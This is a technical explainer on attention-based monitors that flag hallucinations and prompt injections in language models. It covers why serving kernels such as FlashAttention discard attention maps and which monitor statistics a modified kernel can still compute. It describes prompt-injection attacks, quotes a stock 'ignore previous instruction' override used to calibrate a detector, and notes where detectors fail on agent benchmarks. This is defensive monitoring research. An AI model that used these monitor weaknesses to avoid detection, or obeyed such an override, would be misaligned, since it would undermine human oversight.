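# Monitoring language models that produce no attention maps

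## What do attention-based monitors read?

An attention-based monitor is a program that inspects a large language model's attention maps for signs of failure. An attention map is a table of numbers that records how strongly each piece of text draws on each earlier piece while the model processes it. Researchers have built such monitors mainly to catch hallucinations and prompt injections. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the documents given to the model do not support. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task.

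Attention-based monitors are appealing because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its attention weights, so a monitor that reads them doesn't need a second model to judge the text or repeated sampling of answers. But the programs that serve models in production compute attention without storing the map, and many recent models have replaced most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry the past in a fixed-size summary and have no map. How much a monitor loses without the map depends on which numbers it takes from it.

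### From tokens to an attention map

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer adds the outputs of an attention step and a feed-forward network to the hidden state. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and is the only step that moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network works on each token separately.

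An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value for that token. Loosely, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value the content it passes on. To decide how much token i should draw on an earlier token j, the head compares the query of one with the key of the other:

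s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i)]

The head's output for token i is the sum of the values of tokens 1 to i, each multiplied by its weight. The weights a(i, j) make up the attention map, with one row for each reading token and one column for each token read. Every row sums to one, and the entries above the diagonal are empty because no token can read a later one. The logarithm of a row's softmax denominator is its log-sum-exp, or LSE. Anyone who has the LSE can compute a weight without the row's other scores, since a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) − LSE(i)).

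Take a prompt of two tokens, "Translate" and "chien", and an answer of two more, "dog" and a full stop. Suppose that d is 4 and that the full stop's query has dot products of 3.22, 1.39, 0 and 1.39 with the four keys. Division by √4 gives scores of 1.61, 0.69, 0 and 0.69. Their exponentials are 5, 2, 1 and 2, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. With made-up scores for the other rows as well, the whole map might look like this:

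| Reading token | Translate | chien | dog | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 1.00 | | | |
| chien | 0.75 | 0.25 | | |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| . | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The row for "dog" puts heavy weight on "chien", as expected. The row for the full stop puts half its weight on the first token, even though that token has little relevance to the full stop. Heads in real models do this very often, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. A real model also produces many maps for the same text. Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 that many of these studies use, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps.

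### Two phases of serving

A server handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens together, and each head computes all of their rows in its attention map at once. During decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token adds one row to every head's map.

That new row needs the keys of all earlier tokens, and the head's output needs their values. The server stores both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache does not hold queries, because generation never reuses them, but a monitor sometimes needs an old one. For example, once the model has moved on to the full stop, the server still has the key of "dog" but not its query, so it cannot rebuild the row for "dog" from the cache alone.

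A monitor can also wait until the answer is complete, then run the prompt and answer through the model together in one pass, which produces every attention row again. The same method works with a different model, a proxy, when the model that wrote the answer is inaccessible. In either case, the monitor can't stop a bad answer partway through.

### Scoring a monitor

Most papers in this field report AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers score 0.6 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four hallucinated-sound pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some papers multiply the figure by 100.

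AUROC involves no threshold, but a monitor in service has to flag an answer or let it pass. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, therefore put F1 first, with a threshold chosen on separate validation data. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are really bad, with recall, the share of bad cases that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

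If 20 of 100 answers are hallucinated and a monitor flags 25, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 0.67. An F1 score means little without the proportion of hallucinations in the test set. A monitor that flags everything also gets 0.67 on a test set that is half hallucinations. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a baseline that asked Llama-2-7B itself to judge the answers. It reached an F1 of 66.5 with an AUROC of 50.3, which is chance.

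### Monitors that read rows

The simplest thing to ask of a row is how much of it falls on a given stretch of text. In July 2024, early for this field, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, applied the idea to contextual hallucinations, in which the model has the right facts in front of it and still gets them wrong. Their guess was that a model drifting from its source attends less to the source and more to its own recent output. For each row they compute a lookback ratio:

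LR = C / (C + N)

C is the mean weight on the context tokens, and N is the mean weight on the tokens generated so far. Using means keeps a long document from outweighing a short answer. In the example, the full stop has C = (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35 and N = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, so its ratio is 0.70. The method averages each head's ratio over a span of text and feeds the averages for all heads to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

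To create training data, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions, then had GPT-4o mark the hallucinated passages. A classifier trained on the question answering reached an AUROC of 85.3 on the summaries. That figure assumes someone has already divided the text into spans that are either entirely hallucinated or entirely free of hallucination. With a sliding window of eight tokens, which is closer to how a live monitor would work, the AUROC dropped to 66.1. Using the classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations at each step still raised the share of correct summaries on another news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%.

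Such a classifier depends on the specific heads it was trained on. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback features for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation across matching positions was 0.04, so the feature from head 13 of layer 30 in one model does not predict the feature from the same position in the other. Chuang and colleagues had earlier transferred their classifier to a 13-billion-parameter model in the same family by fitting a linear map between the two models' heads. The transferred classifier scored 73.5 for detection on summaries, compared with 84.0 for one trained directly on the larger model.

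Prompt injection calls for a different row. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, look at the last token of the prompt, the one from which the model starts its answer, and add up the weight it puts on the original instruction. The focus score is the average over a selected set of heads H:

FS = mean over H of Σ a(n, j), for j in the instruction

where n is the last prompt token. If "Translate" is the instruction and "chien" the data, the head in the example scores 0.75. An injected command pulls weight away from the instruction and lowers the score. Only some heads react like this. To find them, Hung and colleagues take 30 random sentences that GPT-4 wrote, append a crude "ignore previous instruction" attack to each, and keep the heads for which the normal mean minus four standard deviations still exceeds the attacked mean plus four. The score is ready before the model has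 written a word. On two public collections of attacks it beat earlier detectors by up to 10.0% in AUROC.

That result is from November 2024, and it has not carried over to agents, which are models that call tools and read the results. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on 51 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated banking and workplace-chat data, and found that it performed near chance for most model families. They attribute this to long, structured tool outputs, which break the assumption that a drop in attention to the instruction means an attack. The sample is small, but a trained classifier over all heads also transferred poorly to AgentDojo, so the averaging cannot be the only problem.

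The public code computes the score with a different formula from the paper's. According to Kawasaki and Lee, the code divides the weight on the instruction by the combined weight on the instruction and the data. The two formulas agree in the toy example, where the row contains nothing else, but differ whenever a sink or formatting token receives some of the weight.

### Monitors that read single cells or columns

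The diagonal of the map holds the weight each token puts on itself. LLM-Check, the 2024 method of Sriramanan and colleagues, averages its logarithm over the n tokens of prompt and answer, and then over the heads of a layer:

score = (1/n) × Σ log a(i, i)

The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues. For a triangular matrix, it is also the product of the diagonal entries, so there is no need to compute the eigenvalues separately. In the example, the determinant is 1.00 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.005, and its natural logarithm is −5.30, or −1.32 per token. Processing all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 0.22 seconds per answer on one graphics card.

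On FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages that people had checked for errors, the score reached an AUROC of 72.3 without any training. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it caught only 15% of the hallucinations. On RAGTruth, where the model is given source documents, AUROC ranged from 54 to 64 depending on which model had written the answers. The direction of the effect also varies between models. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinated answers come with more self-attention in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, but with less in most heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A fixed rule such as "low self-attention means hallucinated" would therefore fail on half of these models.

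Reading down a column instead shows how much attention one token receives from everything after it. The sink score of token j is the column's mean:

sink(j) = [a(j, j) + a(j+1, j) + … + a(T, j)] / (T − j + 1)

with T tokens in all. In the example "Translate" scores 0.64, "chien" 0.35, "dog" 0.10 and the full stop 0.20. The method SinkProbe, which Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, introduced in April 2026, keeps the few largest sink scores of every head and trains a logistic regression on them. It came first in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, though in all but two of those wins the margin over the runner-up was below 2%. The top sink is nearly always in the prompt, usually the marker that opens the text. Much of the improvement arrives with the second to fifth sinks, which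 more often lie in the answer.

A column mean is final only when the last row is in, so during generation it keeps changing.

An older family of detectors treats the map as a network and computes the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how things flow through a network. Binkowski and colleagues also proved that, because the map is triangular, each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its diagonal cell. These detectors therefore need only the sink scores, which are computed from the map's columns, and the diagonal.

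### Monitors that need the whole map

Some statistics do not reduce in this way. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) proposes TOHA, a hallucination detector that treats tokens as points and sets the distance between two of them to 1 − a(i, j). Distances within the prompt count as zero. The score is the length of the minimal spanning forest, the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every answer token to the prompt, divided by the number of answer tokens. In the example, "dog" links to "chien" at 0.40 and the full stop to "Translate" at 0.50, for a total of 0.90, or 0.45 per token. A high score indicates that the answer is only weakly connected to the prompt.

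Adding up the shortest link in each row can overstate the forest's total length, because a later token may serve as a bridge for an earlier one. Suppose "dog" had put 0.90 of its weight on itself and 0.10 on "chien", while the full stop split its weight evenly between "dog" and "chien". The shortest links in the two rows would have lengths of 0.90 and 0.50, which add up to 1.40. The forest would join "dog" to the full stop and the full stop to "chien", with a length of 0.50 for each link and a total of 1.00.

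TOHA averages over at most ten attention heads, which it selects using a small labelled set. On the question-answering dataset MS MARCO, it reached an AUROC of 0.76 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.68 for the next best method, a plain measure of uncertainty in the output probabilities. But with Llama-2-7B, the two methods tied at 0.65.

LEMON, from October 2026, needs the most attention data. It is a graph neural network, which learns from points and the links between them, and each link carries the attention weights of all heads in all layers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed it so that its output doesn't depend on the order of a model's heads, to address the mismatch described above. They trained it on some models and tested it on others, using 16 models and six datasets in all. It beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points at detecting hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts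 that get a model to break its safety rules), and added less than 8% overhead to generation.

The prompt-injection detector in *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads a rectangular block of the attention map, which is something between a single row and the whole map. In this block, the tokens of a suspect input attend to the tokens of the instruction that ought to prevail. Jia, Wang and colleagues argue that Attention Tracker discards most of the evidence by averaging a few heads, and that its threshold suits some inputs and not others. They also want to tell hostile instructions from harmless ones, such as a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice. One version of their detector averages the block first, so it needs only sums over rows. The other needs the individual cells because it passes each one through a small network before averaging, and it did consistently better.

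| Monitor | Statistic for one head | Part of the map | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | weight of the last prompt token on the instruction | one row | 0.75 |
| Lookback Lens | mean weight on context against mean weight on answer | two sums in each answer row | 0.70 (last row) |
| LLM-Check | mean logarithm of the diagonal | one cell in each row | −1.32 |
| SinkProbe | largest column means | every column | 0.64 and 0.35 |
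| TOHA | spanning-forest length per answer token | all cells of the answer rows | 0.45 |

A monitor's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. Jalilifard and colleagues derive their features from the curvature of graphs, but they mostly give the classifier row entropy, which measures how evenly a row spreads its weight, and the weight that each token sends to other tokens. Since each row sums to one, that weight is one minus the diagonal cell.

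A monitor that could keep only the row sums of the attention map, and not larger parts of it, would often lose 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC and sometimes 0.04. Binkowski and colleagues compared several of these statistics on the same models, using the same kind of classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B on the question-answering set HaluEvalQA, the diagonal gave an AUROC of 0.849, the lookback ratio 0.879, TOHA's graph distance 0.881 and the sink scores 0.890. On a set of mathematical word problems, the sink scores led the lookback ratio by more, 0.879 to 0.838, and the graph distance came last at 0.809. The models in that comparison have 3 to 12 billion parameters. Jalilifard and colleagues got their weakest results on Qwen3-32B, the one larger reasoning model in their study, and they suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes the spread of attention less informative.

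### Two ways to lose the map

All of these methods need access to the attention weights. Jalilifard and colleagues ran their models with eager attention, the plain implementation, which writes the full map to memory where other programs can read it. Production servers use fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which do the whole computation on the chip and write out only the result. These kernels compute the weights and then discard them, so a modified program could in principle compute any of the statistics above exactly. Binkowski and colleagues concede that using SinkProbe efficiently would require such a specialized kernel. The amount of extra work depends on the statistic, because a sum over a row fits into work the kernel is already doing, while a sum over a column has to wait for rows that are not finished yet.

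A recurrent layer folds each token into a state of fixed size and never computes a weight between one token and another, so even a better kernel would have no attention map to save. One can derive token-to-token weights from the layer's update rule, but these are a different quantity from softmax attention weights. They need not be positive or sum to one, so there is no reason to assume that a threshold tuned on softmax maps will work on them. Hybrid models mix many recurrent layers with a few attention layers, so most of their layers produce no maps, and an ordinary server discards the maps from the rest.

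## Why does a production server never store the attention map?

An attention map takes up too much memory to keep and too much time to move. It holds a weight for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. Eager attention stores a full square table for each head, including the empty half above the diagonal. At two bytes per weight, one layer needs

bytes = 2 × heads × tokens²

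With 32 heads and 4,096 tokens, the attention maps for one layer take up about 1.1 GB. Llama-2-7B has 32 such layers, so storing all of its maps at once for a monitor would take about 34 GB, more than twice the memory its parameters occupy.

| Tokens | Heads | Map of one layer | Rows of one new token, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 1.1 GB | 0.26 MB |
| 32,768 | 32 | 69 GB | 2.1 MB |
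| 1,048,576 | 96 | 211 TB | 201 MB |

Dropping the empty half of each map would halve its size, which hardly matters at 211 TB. The KV cache grows only in proportion to the length of the text. If each head has its own keys and values, with 128 entries each, a layer's map is 16 times as large as its cache at 4,096 tokens and 4,096 times as large at a million.

The sizes in the last column are more manageable, because during decoding each head adds only one row for each new token. But the rows accumulate, and with a context of about a million tokens, a 1,000-token answer would add about 201 GB per layer unless a program summarized each row as it appeared and then deleted it.

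### The time it takes to move a map

Attention maps for short texts are small enough to store, but *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed that storing maps is also slow. A graphics card has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. The Nvidia A100, the card used in the paper, has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Its on-chip memory totals about 20 MB, with 192 KB for each of its 108 processors, and moves an estimated 19 TB per second.

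Eager attention runs as three separate programs, or kernels. The first computes the scores and writes them to main memory. The second reads them back, applies the softmax and writes out the weights. The third reads the weights and uses them to combine the values. A table the size of the map therefore crosses the slow connection to main memory four times. For the 1.1 GB layer above, that is 4.3 GB of traffic, which takes about 2.1 milliseconds at 2 TB per second. The matrix multiplications would take about 0.9 milliseconds at the A100's peak speed, so the card would spend most of its time moving data.

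A fused kernel does all three steps in one program and keeps the scores on the chip. Dao and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 medium, a small language model, with texts of 1,024 tokens. Fusing the steps cut traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it raised the amount of arithmetic from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion operations. These figures include the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the parameters, so they don't measure the speedup on a server, which only runs the model forward.

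### How FlashAttention works through a row

FlashAttention cuts the map into tiles, each holding, for example, the scores of 128 queries against 128 keys. In FlashAttention-2, a tile of queries stays on the chip while tiles of keys and values pass through one after another. The kernel computes a tile of scores, uses it, then overwrites it with the next. At 4,096 tokens, each head has 32 × 32 tiles, and the kernel can skip the 496 that lie wholly above the diagonal.

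The difficulty is the softmax. Its denominator is a sum over the whole row, so no weight is final until the kernel has seen the last key. The solution, called online softmax, is older than FlashAttention. For each row the kernel keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far, m; the denominator so far, ℓ; and the sum of values so far, O, which it has not yet divided by the denominator. It measures every exponential relative to m, because the exponential of a large score would overflow the computer's number format. When a new tile arrives, the kernel updates all three:

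m′ = max(m, largest score in the tile)

ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ exp(s(j) − m′)

O′ = exp(m − m′) × O + Σ exp(s(j) − m′) × v(j)

The sums run over the keys in the new tile. The factor exp(m − m′) converts the old totals to the new reference point.

Suppose a row has scores 2, 0, 3 and 1, split into two tiles of two. The corresponding values are normally vectors, but here they are the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40 to keep the arithmetic short. In the first tile the maximum is 2, so the exponentials are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, which sum to 1.135. The second tile raises the maximum to 3, so the kernel multiplies its old totals by exp(2 − 3) = 0.368 and adds the new terms.

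| Step | Maximum m | Denominator ℓ | Running output O |
|---|---|---|---|
| After scores 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.135 | 12.71 |
| Old totals rescaled | 3 | 0.418 | 4.67 |
| After scores 3 and 1 | 3 | 1.553 | 40.09 |

At the end the kernel divides once, 40.09 / 1.553, and gets 25.81.

The direct calculation gives the same answer. The exponentials of the four scores are 7.389, 1, 20.086 and 2.718, which sum to 31.193. The weights are therefore 0.237, 0.032, 0.644 and 0.087, and the weighted sum of the values is 25.81.

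Based on the first tile alone, the first token's weight would be 1 / 1.135 = 0.88, but its final weight is 0.24. The kernel never corrects the 0.88, because it divides the finished output and not the individual weights. The finished attention map therefore doesn't exist even on the chip. The kernel holds each weight only briefly, and without a scaling factor that isn't known until the end of the row.

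### What the kernel leaves behind

The kernel in *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) writes two things to main memory: the output for each token and head, and the LSE. The LSE is the final maximum plus the logarithm of the final denominator, which in the example is 3 + log 1.553 = 3.440. Calculating the LSE directly gives the same value, log 31.193 = 3.440.

The LSE is saved for training, because the backward pass needs the attention weights again, and recomputing them from the queries, keys and LSE is faster than loading a stored map. In the example, the first token's weight is recomputed as exp(2 − 3.440) = 0.237. The first FlashAttention saved the maximum and the denominator separately, and Dao later merged them into the LSE. At four bytes each, the LSEs of the 32-head layer take about half a megabyte, roughly 1/2,000 the size of the map.

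Some kernels save a number other than the LSE. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) computes the exponentials relative to a fixed reference point where it can, and saves the inverse of the denominator. Anyone who knows the reference point can still calculate the LSE, but a monitor written for one kernel may receive a different quantity from another.

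Dao and colleagues proved that FlashAttention returns the same output as ordinary attention, without approximating the result or skipping any tokens. On real hardware the last digits can differ, because computers round after each operation and the two methods add the terms in a different order. In rare cases, this could change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces next. Otherwise the model behaves as it would with eager attention, and an operator who switches to a fused kernel loses only access to the attention weights.

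Even the eager map is inexact, because it usually stores weights in BF16, a two-byte format with a rounding error of up to about 0.4%. The weight 0.6439 in the example becomes 0.6445. Volodichev and colleagues compared both methods with a high-precision reference and found that statistics computed inside the kernel were roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times more accurate than the same statistics computed from a stored map.

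### FlashAttention in 2026

None of the later versions of FlashAttention stores the map. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among the A100's processors and reached 50–73% of the card's peak speed, up from 25–40%. FlashAttention-3, from 2024, targets Nvidia's Hopper cards, the generation after the A100, and added 8-bit arithmetic. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention-3's 8-bit kernels had 2.6 times less numerical error than a baseline 8-bit version.

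FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, a card from the newer Blackwell generation. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) redesigned the kernel for Blackwell, which doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not that of exponentials. Each processor on a B200 can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 128 by 128 scores with 128 entries per query, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles.

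Zadouri and colleagues therefore compute 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on units normally used for other arithmetic. The polynomial is about 600 times less precise than the dedicated hardware, but rounding to BF16 hides nearly all of the difference. They also skip most of the rescaling by updating the kernel's reference point only if the new maximum would change the scale by more than a factor of 256. In the example, the kernel would keep the reference at 2 when the score of 3 arrives. The denominator would then end at 4.221 instead of 1.553, but the LSE would still be 2 + log 4.221 = 3.440 and the output 25.81.

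FlashAttention-4 reached 71% of the B200's peak and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's library. Newer versions have adopted many of the same techniques and perform about as well. The kernel that Stashuk and colleagues describe was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. Most of that gain is of little use to a server that generates text, because the new kernel was 1.5% slower on the forward pass when tokens could not attend to later ones.

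The newest low-precision kernels weaken the claim that fused attention equals ordinary attention. *MpFA* (2026) presents a kernel that uses 4-bit queries and keys and 8-bit values, and *FLAMIA* (2026) has 4-bit and 8-bit kernels for training. A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 different numbers, so the scores change even when each small block of numbers has its own scale. If a server used such a kernel, a monitor that later recomputed the map in BF16 would get somewhat different weights from those used to generate the answer.

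### Asking a serving library for the weights

A user who requests attention weights may get an error, an empty result or a silent switch to eager attention. All three have occurred in Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running models. By default, it uses SDPA, a PyTorch function that chooses the fastest available kernel on Nvidia cards. The version 5.12 documentation, *Attention backends*, lists the weights as an optional return value of an attention function but does not specify how each kernel handles a request for them.

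The empty result is the easiest to miss because the model runs normally but returns a list of attention maps with "None" for every layer. Loading the model with eager attention fixes this.

A user of the speech-recognition model Whisper needed a timestamp for each word. In a forum post titled *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, the user reported that the SDPA and FlashAttention code rejected the request for attention weights as incompatible. The timestamps seemed to work only with eager attention, so an ordinary product feature, not just a monitor, depended on the attention map.

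A silent switch can also cause errors. The library's code for Llama models used to change to eager attention when a user of SDPA requested the weights. At first this fallback mishandled the mask, the rule that stops tokens from reading later ones, so requesting the weights could change what the model computed. The repair, transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, included tests to check that both routes give the same output.

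In the Transformers library, safe practice is to select eager attention explicitly and check that the output includes the maps. The library can switch kernels without reloading the model, so an operator can generate text with a fused kernel and then replay selected texts with eager attention. The replay needs the memory calculated above, which limits it to fairly short texts.

vLLM, a widely used open-source server, offers less. In its FlashAttention code, which supports versions 3 and 4, the function that runs an attention layer has no argument for requesting weights and returns only the output. That was already so in vLLM 0.15.1. A monitor has nothing to switch on and has to modify the server or run the text again elsewhere. The same code can return the LSE during decoding, which vLLM needs in order to combine partial results when it splits one conversation's KV cache across several cards.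 SGLang, another open-source server, also relies on fused kernels in normal use, so it has no stored map to return either.

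## Which attention statistics survive without the map?

Volodichev and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a modified kernel can compute most of the statistics that monitors use, exactly and without storing the attention map. They sorted attention statistics into four tiers by the work each adds to FlashAttention, and wrote kernels for every tier except the dense one.

| Tier | Statistics | Scores computed again | Numbers stored per head |
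|---|---|---|---|
| Fused | weight on the prompt, entropy, effective support, largest weight | none | a few per answer token |
| Lookup | weight on the token itself, the previous token or the first token | a few per answer token | a few per answer token |
| Rescore | column sums, sink scores | all | about one per token of the text |
| Dense | graph measures such as TOHA's | all | every weight in the answer's rows |

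The kernels summarize only the answer's rows. Prompt tokens cannot attend to the answer, so an ordinary kernel can process the prompt. The modified kernel then compares the answer's queries with the keys of both the prompt and the answer. With a 7,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, it summarizes 200 rows instead of 7,200. The kernels are meant for a proxy model that processes a finished answer, so the whole answer is available from the start.

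### Totals that build up during the pass

The row used earlier to explain online softmax had scores 2, 0, 3 and 1, in two tiles of two. Suppose that the first two keys belong to the prompt and the other two to the answer. The prompt mass is the share of the row's attention that falls on the prompt. To get it, the kernel keeps one more running total, A, which is the part of the denominator ℓ that comes from prompt keys:

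A′ = exp(m − m′) × A + Σ exp(s(j) − m′), for the prompt keys j in the new tile

After the first tile, A and ℓ are both 1.135. The second tile holds no prompt keys, but it raises the maximum from 2 to 3, so the kernel multiplies A by 0.368 to get 0.418. At the end, the kernel divides A by the final denominator, which gives a prompt mass of 0.418 / 1.553 = 0.269. The final weights of the two prompt tokens, 0.237 and 0.032, also add up to 0.269. The lookback ratio can be computed from the prompt mass and the two token counts. With two keys on each side, it is also 0.269.

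Volodichev and colleagues prove a lemma that covers every sum of this form:

F(i) = Σ a(i, j)^α × g(i, j, s(i, j))

The power α is a whole number of at least 1, and g is any function of the two positions and the score. The kernel can add up a row's weights, or their squares or cubes, after multiplying each by g, which it can compute when it processes that key. The proof uses the fact that every provisional weight in a row is off by the same factor. A sum of α-th powers is therefore off by that factor to the power α, and one division by ℓ^α at the end corrects it. Whole powers are products of exponentials that the kernel has already computed, so it needs no new ones. The memory for each row does not grow with the length of the text.

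| Statistic | α | g | Calculation in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mass | 1 | 1 for prompt keys, otherwise 0 | 0.418 / 1.553 | 0.269 |
| Entropy | 1 | the score | 3.440 − 3.871 / 1.553 | 0.95 |
| Effective support | 2 | 1 | 1.553² / 1.156 | 2.09 |
| Largest weight | none needed | none needed | 1 / 1.553 | 0.644 |

Entropy is −Σ a log a. Because log a is the score minus the LSE, entropy equals the LSE minus the weighted average score, and the kernel only has to accumulate that average. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) gives the same derivation for video generation models and includes a kernel that also accumulates the mean distance over which a token attends. Effective support is one divided by the sum of squared weights. It would be 4 if the row's weight were spread evenly over the four tokens, so 2.09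 means that the row attends to roughly two of them.

The largest weight needs no accumulator. The key with the highest score contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, so its weight is 1 divided by the denominator, provided m is the true maximum. FlashAttention-4 does not always update m, so in the example this formula would give 1 / 4.221 = 0.237, which is the first token's weight, not the largest. Such a kernel would have to track the maximum separately. The other three statistics are correct for any value of m.

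The lemma doesn't cover some row summaries, such as the number of weights above 0.5. The weights can change until the pass ends: the first token's weight was 0.88 after one tile but 0.24 at the end. Such a count therefore requires reading the scores again once the LSE is final.

### Single cells

A monitor can compute specific cells afterwards from the LSE if they are chosen in advance. In the example, the row's LSE is 3.440. The last key is the reading token itself, with a score of 1, so the logarithm of the diagonal cell is 1 − 3.440 = −2.440. The weight on the previous token is exp(3 − 3.440) = 0.644, and the weight on the first token is 0.237, as before.

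Volodichev and colleagues collect the cells in a small separate kernel that reads the queries, keys and LSEs. The main pass could have collected them instead, but the separate kernel works after any attention kernel that saves the LSE, and an operator can change the positions without recompiling anything.

Lookups also give one sink score with little computation. The monitor adds up each answer token's weight on the first token to get the first token's column sum. This is enough for a monitor that needs only that score. SinkProbe also uses the next few sinks, which can't be located until every column has been summed.

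### Why column sums need a second pass

A fifth token's row has scores 2, 0, 1, 1 and 1. After the first tile, it has the same values as the row above: a maximum of 2, a denominator of 1.135 and a provisional contribution of 1 to the first token's column. Once the later keys are processed, the first token's final weight is 0.237 in the old row and 0.447 in the new one, so its column sum over both is 0.684. A kernel that added the contributions as they arrived would hold a total of 2. That total could not be corrected to 0.684, because each row needs its own correction factor and the contributions have already been added together. Keeping every contribution separate until its row is finished would amount to storing the map.

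Another problem is that a GPU works on many rows at once, so several processors would try to update the same column total at the same time. *MiniKV* (2024) describes this conflict and a way to avoid both problems. An ordinary pass computes the output and saves the LSEs. A second kernel then processes the columns in parallel, recomputing each score and using the saved LSE to convert it into a final weight.

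The rescore kernel of Volodichev and colleagues works the same way. Each running copy handles one tile of keys, loops over all the answer rows that can attend to it, and writes its totals once. They took the loop from FlashAttention's backward pass, which multiplies the transposed attention map by the gradient of the output to find the gradient of the values. Replacing the output gradient with a column of ones gives the column sums of the map. This second kernel repeats every exponential of the answer's attention but only half of the multiplications, because it doesn't use the values.

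### Which monitor belongs where

The table extends the classification to the other monitors described earlier, and to two that Volodichev and colleagues also support. RAUQ uses the attention weight from each token to the previous one. INTRYGUE combines the uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities with the sink scores of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

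| Monitor | What it needs | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | prompt mass | fused |
| Attention Tracker | weight on the instruction in one prompt row | fused |
| AlignSentinel, averaged version | weight on the instruction in several prompt rows | fused |
| Curvature features of Jalilifard and colleagues | mainly row entropy and the diagonal | fused and lookup |
| LLM-Check | diagonal | lookup |
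| RAUQ | previous token | lookup |
| SinkProbe | largest column means | rescore |
| INTRYGUE | largest column mean in induction heads | rescore |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | column means minus the diagonal | rescore and lookup |
| TOHA | spanning forest over all links | dense |
| LEMON | every link, for every head | dense |
| AlignSentinel, cell-by-cell version | every cell of a block | dense |

Attention Tracker and AlignSentinel fit the lemma, but they use prompt rows, which the existing kernels skip. To include these rows, an operator would have to count them as part of the answer. The entries for LLM-Check and SinkProbe are modified versions that average over only the answer's rows, whereas the original methods also include the prompt's. Volodichev and colleagues have not tested whether the modified versions detect hallucinations equally well, so the published accuracy figures may not apply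 to them.

A monitor in the dense tier may have a usable substitute in a less demanding tier. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared LEMON with a single sum, the average weight that the last prompt token puts on the instruction, as predictors of whether a jailbreak would succeed. The sum averaged an AUROC of 58.5 over six models, against 65.0 for the better version of LEMON. On Qwen2.5-3B, the sum scored higher, 67.6 to 64.8. Neither predictor scored high, but the sum needs no training.

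### What the statistics cost

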